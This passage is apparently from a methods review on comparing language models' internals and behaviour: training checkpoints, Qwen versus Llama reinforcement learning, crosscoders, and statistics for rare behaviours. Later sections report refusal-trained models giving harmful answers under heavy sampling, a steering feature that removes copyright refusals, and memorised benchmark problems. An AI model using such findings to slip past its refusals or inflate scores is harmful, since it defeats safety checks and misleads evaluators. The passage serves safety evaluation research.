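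If the large model could already multiply, better prediction in general does not explain its advantage, and the researcher can look for something that the extra capacity made possible. If it could not, it learned the skill as it improved later, and its own earlier checkpoint is probably a better negative model than the small model. Size may still matter, because the small model may never be able to reach a loss of 2.3.

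The same method could clarify Trott's finding that 1-back heads appear earlier in larger models. He compared model sizes at equal numbers of updates, where larger models usually have a lower loss. If the four curves coincided when plotted against loss, the earlier onset would reflect faster learning in general; otherwise, size would have a more specific effect on these heads.

Two models with equal loss can still differ in other ways. The larger model reaches that loss after fewer tokens, and the two may have different strengths. Matching on loss can also hide the effect under study if the behaviour itself lowers the loss. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads form during a visible bump in the loss curve, whereas learning arithmetic would barely change it. Matching on loss is therefore safer for a study of multiplication than for one of induction. If a behaviour substantially affects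 the loss, the researcher could match models by their loss on text where the behaviour makes no difference.

### More checkpoints and more seeds

A researcher can establish that a mechanism came before a behaviour only if the checkpoints are closer together than the two events. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per update, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form corresponds to roughly updates 1,200 to 2,400. Pythia has just one checkpoint in that range, at update 2,000. Someone training a new model could save checkpoints much more often around the expected transition.

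Ablating the mechanism at every checkpoint makes the timing more informative. Trott reports that, in work with Rivière on ambiguous words, ablating the relevant heads did not affect performance early in training, when the model could not yet separate the meanings. Once the model could separate them, the same ablation impaired performance. The effect was weaker in larger models because several heads did similar work.

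Repeating the analysis over seeds guards against a coincidence in one run. If both orders were equally likely, a mechanism would come before a behaviour in all nine runs only once in 512 times. But a confounder could produce the same order every time, so a consistent order does not prove causation. Comparing sizes also requires repeated seeds, since the success rate can change with size even when both success and failure remain possible.

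A causal link can exist even without a correlation across seeds. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of grammatical attention and the models' abilities among their ordinary BERT runs, yet suppressing this attention reduced grammar accuracy. They suggest that the attention pattern may only need to reach a threshold. If every ordinary run passes that threshold, comparing those runs cannot show what happens below it.

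How many seeds a study needs may depend on model size and training stage. Trott describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025), who found that the predictions of different Pythia seeds converge sharply, then diverge, then slowly converge again. The second convergence is weaker or slower in small models, so a single small model is a less reliable guide to others of its size than a single large model is.

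## What can comparisons across model families isolate?

Comparing model families can test whether a finding depends on the training data or architecture. Comparisons within Pythia cannot, because all its models were trained on the same English text and share one basic architecture. If a circuit from a Pythia model also appears in Llama (Meta's openly released family) and Qwen (Alibaba's), it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training recipe. Models from different families also tend to differ in behaviour more than models trained from different seeds, so researchers can often find clear positive and negative models without training any.

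The drawback is that families also differ in nearly everything else, including training data, architecture and post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They also have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One might split 4096 into four digits and another into "409" and "6". This could easily affect multiplication, given how much spaces between digits helped Satariyan and colleagues' models.

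### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

The best-known comparison of two families concerns reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion weights. The task was Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

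Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count how often each habit occurred. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so size does not explain the difference in habits.

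At this point the habits were only one of many differences between the families. Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama to use the habits. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown problems using particular habits, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, they replaced the Countdown solutions with mathematical web pages. A larger Qwen model had sorted these pages by whether they contained the habits and rewritten them as questions, reasoning and answers.

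| Llama's extra training before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with all four habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | Same as with right answers |
| Solutions with no reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions with filler text as long as the real reasoning | 30–35% |
| Web pages rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
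| Web pages with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison, because every model in the table has Llama's architecture, tokeniser and original training. The filler text rules out longer answers as the explanation, and the wrong answers rule out access to correct solutions. The web pages with few habits rule out practice alone with mathematical text in the new format, at least in the amount used (8.3 million tokens). That last control is imperfect, because the larger Qwen model was instructed to include the habits when it rewrote the pages rich in them, so Llama may have picked up other features of how Qwen reasons.

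The experiments show that adding the habits is enough to close the gap on this task. It is less clear whether Qwen needed them. Qwen did worse and stopped using the habits after training on solutions with no reasoning, but that training discouraged every kind of written reasoning. The four habits are also behaviours, so Gandhi and colleagues explain one difference in behaviour by another. They did not look for the mechanisms that make Qwen backtrack or keep Llama from doing so.

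### Where Qwen's advantage came from

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, studied the same two models on school and competition mathematics. Here Llama failed in a different way, typically giving a final answer at once and then repeating itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 20 billion more tokens before reinforcement learning and varied the text. One collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains, while another, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal gains and did not stop the repetition. With a longer programme of 200 billion tokens followed by 20 billion more, Llama models performed about as well after reinforcement learning as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

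The gap closed without changes to the architecture or tokeniser, so neither is needed to explain it. But closing a gap with better data does not prove that a difference in data caused it, and little is public about Qwen's training data. The two studies also do not settle how much the four habits matter. Wang and colleagues used about 2,400 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues and did not select them for the habits. The successful pages may have contained enough examples of backtracking, or they may have helped in some other way.

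The results in *Spurious Rewards* make Qwen's advantage harder to interpret. The paper reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 models or on OLMo 2, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI.

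*Spurious Rewards* proposes that the training algorithm limits how much each update can change the model, in a way that favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they don't run, and they solve more problems when they reason this way. Under uninformative rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%. Increasing code reasoning cannot be the only way random rewards help, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also improved a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, and that model almost never wrote code.

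Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a benchmark released later, both rates were 0%. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

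They conclude that memorised problems explain the effect and that greater mathematical ability does not. The evidence for memorisation is very strong. Their argument against ability is weaker, because the arithmetic problems demand long exact calculations, and a model could be good at word problems without being good at those. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Training partly reversed this drop, which accounts for part of Qwen's apparent gain. Using the same prompt format for every model can therefore distort a comparison between families. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the Countdown result, since Gandhi and colleagues generated those problems at random.

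Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the differences between families by comparing two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of pretraining, the long first stage that uses mostly web text. The other came five billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to more carefully chosen data. Both checkpoints were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. The test problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them.

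| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more with both sets of answers. In the second row, however, the best run accounts for most of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The last row is more convincing because its other 15 runs still gained nearly 12 points on average.

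So random rewards can help a model from a family that earlier seemed not to benefit, even without any memorised answers. These results are easier to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues than they first appear, because they also found training with random rewards very unstable and were looking for reliable improvement, whereas Mao and colleagues were interested in the performance some runs can reach.

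The experiment also shows that a label such as "OLMo" can be misleading, because checkpoints of the same model can respond very differently to the same training. Two OLMo checkpoints initially scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of Qwen's response to random rewards as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, algorithms and models.

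### When twenty models count as two

Adding more models from the same families does little to separate the possible causes. Suppose a researcher tests ten models from family A and ten from family B on multiplication. Every model in family A has an internal part M, and no model in family B does.

| | Can multiply | Cannot multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Family A (all have M) | 9 | 1 |
| Family B (all lack M) | 1 | 9 |

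Models with M succeed 80 percentage points more often, and the odds ratio is 81. If the 20 models were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 900 studies. But the models inherited M, or its absence, from two ancestors. They may also have inherited a tokeniser, a body of training data and hundreds of other internal features this way, and each would fit the table exactly as well as M does. Even if M were irrelevant, there would be a one in two chance that the more successful family was the one with M.

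Comparisons within each family don't help either, because M never varies there and so cannot explain why one model in family A fails or one in family B succeeds.

Genetic association studies, which look for gene variants that are more common in people with a given trait, face the same problem. A study of people from many countries might find a variant associated with eating with chopsticks only because the variant is more common in East Asia, where most people learn to use chopsticks as children. Ancestry confounds the association because it affects both the genes people carry and the customs they grow up with. Geneticists can adjust for ancestry statistically, or compare siblings who differ in the variant. For models, the equivalent of the sibling comparison is to compare two members of one family that differ in M.

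Biologists who compare species developed a more general method. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species are not independent observations. He imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits can appear strongly correlated across all 40 even if they are unrelated within either group. His solution was to analyse differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. For two species $i$ and $j$ with the same immediate ancestor, the standardised difference in a trait $x$ is

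$$\frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ measure how much evolution each has undergone since they separated. This difference reflects only changes after the split, so it does not depend on anything they both inherited. One then estimates the ancestor's trait, compares the ancestor with its own closest relative, and continues down the tree. A tree of $n$ species yields $n-1$ differences, and the question becomes whether differences in one trait go with differences in the other.

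The 20 models yield 19 independent differences: nine within family A, nine within family B, and one between the families. M differs only between the families, so the case for M rests on one comparison. Ten more models from each family would add 20 differences, none of which involve M. A pair of related models from a third family, one with M and one without, would be more useful than those 20 models.

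Felsenstein's method assumes that traits drift at random along a branching tree. This assumption suits measurements such as body weight better than parts that are either present or absent. It suits AI models even less, because developers change them deliberately and sometimes abruptly. Model lineages also mix. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of one of its own models, so it has ancestors in both families. Even so, the advice to count independent changes instead of models still holds.

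Training the habits into Llama avoids the ancestry problem, as a sibling comparison does, because the treated and untreated models have the same ancestor and differ only in what the researchers did to them.

### Inferring ancestry from outputs

Researchers cannot count lineages if they don't know which models are related, and developers often don't say. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics that needs only a model's outputs. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as a variant of it. The similarity between models 1 and 2 is

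$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2\right)}}$$

where $P_1(a \mid g)$ is how often model 1 continues prompt $g$ with token $a$. The distance between the models is $-\log S$. Suppose that there is only one prompt, that model 1 continues it with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, and that model 2 does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then $S$ is about 0.94 and the distance is about 0.06. Two models that never choose the same token have a similarity of zero.

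Models may also split the same word into different tokens. One model might produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" followed by "den", so comparing first tokens would count these as different answers. When tokenisers differ, Yax and colleagues therefore compare the first four characters of the output.

They settled on 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model, and applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. A standard algorithm then turned the distances into family trees. The inferred tree had the correct shape for five Mistral models whose history was known, and the method mostly grouped models into their known families.

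Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict benchmark scores. Because related models tend to have similar scores, they tested the predictor on each family in turn after training it on all the others. The same precaution would help test a claim that M predicts multiplication. But with only families A and B, leaving one out means that M never varies in the training data, so the predictor cannot learn how M relates to multiplication.

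Distances based on outputs are an imperfect guide to ancestry, because two unrelated models may produce similar text if their developers collected the same web pages. This hardly matters for controlling confounders, since shared data is also a reason to doubt that models are independent. A more serious risk is that the behaviour under study affects the distances. If the prompts are lines of mathematics, models that are good at mathematics may look related, and adjusting for the distances would then remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

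### One set of features for two models

Neurons in models from different families do not correspond, and the models' layers may differ in width. To find out how two such models differ inside, a researcher can use a crosscoder, a network that describes both with one shared list of items called features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder.

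Both models first read the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations, selects a small number of features, and tries to rebuild each model's activations from them. Feature $i$ has two vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which are its contributions to the activations of models A and B. Comparing their lengths shows which model the feature belongs to:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

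A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to model A.

Researchers originally used crosscoders to compare a model with its own fine-tuned descendant. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply them to models with different architectures. They noticed that an ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. They therefore divided the features in advance into those shared by both models, those that can contribute only to model A, and those that can contribute only to model B. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the truly exclusive concepts, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

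They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers. Because the models' tokenisers differ, the comparison first required lining up stretches of text with the same content.

Even if a feature is forbidden from contributing to the other model, that model may still have something similar, because the crosscoder could give each model its own copy of the same concept. To check for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's and used it to translate a feature's vector. They then steered both models by adding the vector to their activations while they generated text. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means that the feature had no similar effect in the other model.

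One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the feature produced something like propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. A feature exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority. Both features scored 5 for exclusivity. Across 30 prompts, each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

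These experiments give good evidence about the production question in Qwen, because changing the feature changed the answers. They leave much of the difference question open. Llama may represent the same political concept in a form that a linear map cannot translate, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge. The experiments also do not establish whether Qwen acquired the feature from its general training data or from deliberate post-training.

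The method does not find every feature reliably. Across three crosscoder seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one twice. Most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% set aside as exclusive, so there were at least 6,500 exclusive features to examine, and some will look interesting by chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to identify candidate features, then checking them with steering and other tests.

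In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Steering away from it removed the refusals, while steering towards it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this difference in advance, so it is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences. The other model in that comparison was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in which they again found a Communist Party feature. That model descends from Qwen3-8B's base model, so the two Communist Party findings come from related models and are weaker evidence than two independent ones, although they present the second as a replication in a separate model.

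### Reading the outputs instead

Some of these differences are visible without access to a model's internals. A language model given enough answers from Qwen and Llama about Chinese politics could presumably detect that they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be learned from outputs alone. They gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's text.

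They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis identifies the right model on those prompts. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. One pair was a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. Only the first method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

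The first method's descriptions were usually more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

This does not show that crosscoders are unnecessary, because the autoencoder in the second method took text as input rather than the internals of the compared models, and none of the pairs came from different families. A fair test would apply a crosscoder and a language model to the same Llama and Qwen models and check which differences each one finds. Until someone does that, it makes sense to compare outputs first, because this takes few resources and also works on closed models.

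Comparing outputs can only reveal differences that the prompts bring out. One of the models Kempf and colleagues examined had been fine-tuned to assume its user was female, and neither method detected this. The assumption could have shown up in responses to only a few of the 1,000 prompts, and even there it rarely did.

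## How is a rare behaviour studied?

A behaviour can be rare because a model seldom shows it, as with the model that assumed its user was female, or because few models have it. In the first case, the researcher needs more answers from that model, or a way to estimate the rate without waiting for examples. In the second, the researcher needs an efficient way to choose which models to examine.

### How many answers a test needs

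The expression rate is the share of a model's responses, on a fixed set of prompts, that show the behaviour. If this rate is $p$, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the highest rate that remains plausible after a test finds no cases.

| Answers sampled | Chance of seeing at least one case | 95% upper bound if there are none |
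|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

Most tests of 1,000 answers would therefore label this model negative. Small tests can also make models seem to differ when they don't. If two models both show the behaviour at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 17% chance that it will appear in exactly one of them when each is tested on 1,000 answers. A researcher who then compared their internals would be trying to explain a difference produced by chance in sampling.

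The upper bounds come from the "rule of three", which medical researchers use for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a $p$ of about $3/n$, and any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. This matters for models too, because the upper bound doubles if a scoring program misses half of the real cases.

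An upper bound on a behaviour's rate is not an estimate of that rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A model with no cases in 100 answers has a much higher bound than one with no cases in 10,000, but only because it was tested on fewer answers.

The expression rate also doesn't show why a behaviour is rare. One model might always show the behaviour on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while another might show it in one of every 1,000 answers to any prompt. Both have a rate of 0.1%, but the explanation for the first has to include what is special about the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Drawing 1,000 answers to a single randomly chosen prompt would reveal the behaviour at least once 63% of the time in the second model and 0.1% of the time in the first.

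### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Safety tests often take only one answer per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five models trained to refuse them. They compared the results with a single "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token.

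| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it responded harmfully to more.

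Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the sample grows. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm at least once. The figure for Olmo was 17.9%, which suggests that the judge errs less often, at least on answers like Olmo's.

Sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion. At that rate, a researcher would need about three billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

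Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. For $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten. In 1,000 attempts the altered copy will produce it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as only one thousandth of a case, so the estimate is 0.1 cases in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

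With 1,000 answers per request, these estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Ordinary sampling cannot check the lowest estimates, such as one in ten million. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

The estimates can also vary greatly with a prompt's wording. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A difference between two models' expression rates is therefore hard to interpret unless both were given exactly the same prompts.

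### Forecasting from a small test

A released model may answer millions of times as many queries as its developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting what will happen at that larger scale. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the behaviour. Even if no answer in a test shows the behaviour, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the method extrapolates from the highest.

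Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimate these by converting each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.

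Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $e^{-16}$ (about 1 in 9 million), and one in 1,000 has at least $e^{-8}$ (about 1 in 3,000). The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this continues, one query in 10,000 will reach $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, and one in 100,000 will reach $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no cases of the behaviour, but extrapolating from its results would predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that elicits the behaviour about one time in seven.

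The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The maximum of many random quantities tends towards one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, which produces the straight line. They argue informally for this choice but rely mainly on how well the forecasts work.

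To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics on which models should withhold information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

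The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

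Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence per topic, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries.

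They also forecast the chance of at least one case when each query gets a single answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier detection formula with a separate probability $p_i$ for each query. The overall probability can be high even if no individual query is likely to work.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later queries. This assumption fails if people adapt their queries to the model's refusals or start using the model for new purposes. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores are already extreme enough for the straight line to hold. Because it uses so few points, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The published method gives no margin of error. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond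 the evidence.

Researchers could still use such forecasts to screen candidate negative models. If a model shows no cases in 1,000 queries but has a high forecast for 100,000 queries, it may not be a true negative, and another model would make a clearer contrast.

### Choosing models by what they do

If only one model in 100 has a behaviour, a random sample of 100 models will contain about one that has it. Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases and often use a case-control study. They recruit people who have the disease (cases) and comparable people who don't (controls), then check which of them had a suspected cause. For models, this means examining every available model that has the behaviour and, for each one, several comparable models that don't.

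Suppose 20 of 2,000 models show the behaviour, and the suspected cause is an internal part, M. The researcher examines those 20 and 80 randomly chosen models that do not show it.

| | Positive models | All negative models | Sampled negative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With M | 12 | 198 | 8 |
| Without M | 8 | 1,782 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 80 |

The odds ratio, which compares the odds of having M in the two groups, is 13.5 whether we use all the negative models or only the sample. With $a$ and $b$ for the positive models with and without M, $c$ and $d$ for the negative ones, and $f$ for the fraction of negative models sampled, the sample gives

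$$\frac{a \times fd}{b \times fc} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

so $f$ cancels out. (A real sample would deviate a little from these proportions by chance.) The frequency of the behaviour doesn't survive in the same way. It is 1% among all 2,000 models but 20% in the sample, simply because the researcher chose four negatives per positive. A researcher who knows $f$ can recover the true frequencies by dividing the sampled negative counts by it.

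When a behaviour is rare, the odds ratio also approximates how many times as likely the behaviour is in models with M as in models without it, which is easier to interpret. In the whole population, that ratio is 12.8, close to the odds ratio of 13.5. Calculating it directly from the sample would give 6, less than half the true value.

This works only if the chance of sampling a negative model does not depend on whether it has M. Suppose the researcher prefers well-known models, and negative models with M are twice as likely to be well known. Models with M would then be overrepresented among the sampled negatives, and the odds ratio would fall to about 6.75. The negative models must also come from the same population as the positive ones.

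King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the problem to political science, where wars can be thousands of times rarer than non-wars. They also pointed out that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events.

### How many negative models per positive

Examining more negative models makes the odds ratio more precise, but with diminishing returns. The variance of its logarithm is approximately

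$$\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}$$

and extra negative models shrink only the last two terms. If M is about equally common in both groups, a study with $m$ negatives per positive has an efficiency of $m/(m+1)$ compared with one that has unlimited negatives. This gives 50% for one negative per positive, 80% for four and 83% for five. Medical researchers therefore often stop at four. As *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* notes, a fifth control makes a study only 4% more efficient.

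The formula assumes an odds ratio close to 1, and it overstates the efficiency of small samples of negatives if M is rare among them. In the example, the odds ratio is 13.5 and M is present in only 10% of negative models, so four negatives per positive give an efficiency of about 60% instead of 80%. Even so, the main limit on precision is that there are only 20 positive models. With 80 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 4 to 43, and examining the other 1,900 negatives would narrow it only to about 5 to 33.

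Researchers who search through many internal parts have a stronger reason to use more than four controls per case. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, point out that the rule of four is based on the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Geneticists who test thousands of genes use much stricter thresholds to avoid false alarms. At a threshold of 0.0000025, a study with a 20% chance of detecting a real association with one control per case would have a 57% chance with four and a 76% chance with 50. At 0.05, a study that also had a 20% chance with one control per case would never exceed about 35%, however many controls it had.

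The same threshold would suit a search through 20,000 features of a model, since 0.05 divided by 20,000 is 0.0000025. In the example, a standard exact test gives M a p-value of about 0.000007, which narrowly misses the threshold. With ten negatives per positive in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.0000007, which meets it.

Studies of how two causes combine also need more negatives than the formula implies. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* reports calculated efficiencies for matched designs of about 40% with one control per case and 68% with three, where the formula gives 50% and 75%. This matters for a skill like five-digit multiplication, which Qiu and colleagues' model learned only after several changes were made together.

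### Scoring many models and examining few

A nested case-control study draws its cases and controls from a larger group whose outcomes the researchers already know. For example, the Nurses' Health Study followed 91,523 women in the United States who had no cancer at the start, and 2,341 of them had developed breast cancer by 1993, 14 years later. Information about hormonal contraceptives was easy to collect, so researchers could compare all the women, but measuring how active each woman's genes were would have been expensive and would have used up stored blood. Testing only the women who developed breast cancer and four controls for each would take 11,705 tests, about 13% of the number needed for everyone.

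Similarly, running a multiplication test on 2,000 models takes much less work than tracing circuits in each of them. A researcher could score all 2,000, then trace circuits only in the 20 that test positive and 80 matched negatives.

No interpretability study appears to have used this design. Some have carried out the easier first stage. Zhao and colleagues scored 200 seeds at each model size, and Yax and colleagues compared the outputs of 156 models. Neither group then examined the internals of every positive model and a sample of matched negatives. In medicine, *Comparison of nested case-control and survival analysis methodologies* reports results similar to those from analysing the full group, which suggests that sampling the negatives loses little.

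Matching lets the researcher remove known confounders. Each positive model could be matched with negatives that share its base model and size and have about the same perplexity. The analysis then has to compare models within each matched set. With one negative per positive, the odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the positive model has M, divided by the number in which only the negative model does. If there are nine pairs of the first kind and three of the second, the odds ratio is 3. Pairs in which both models have M, or neither does, do not affect the ratio.

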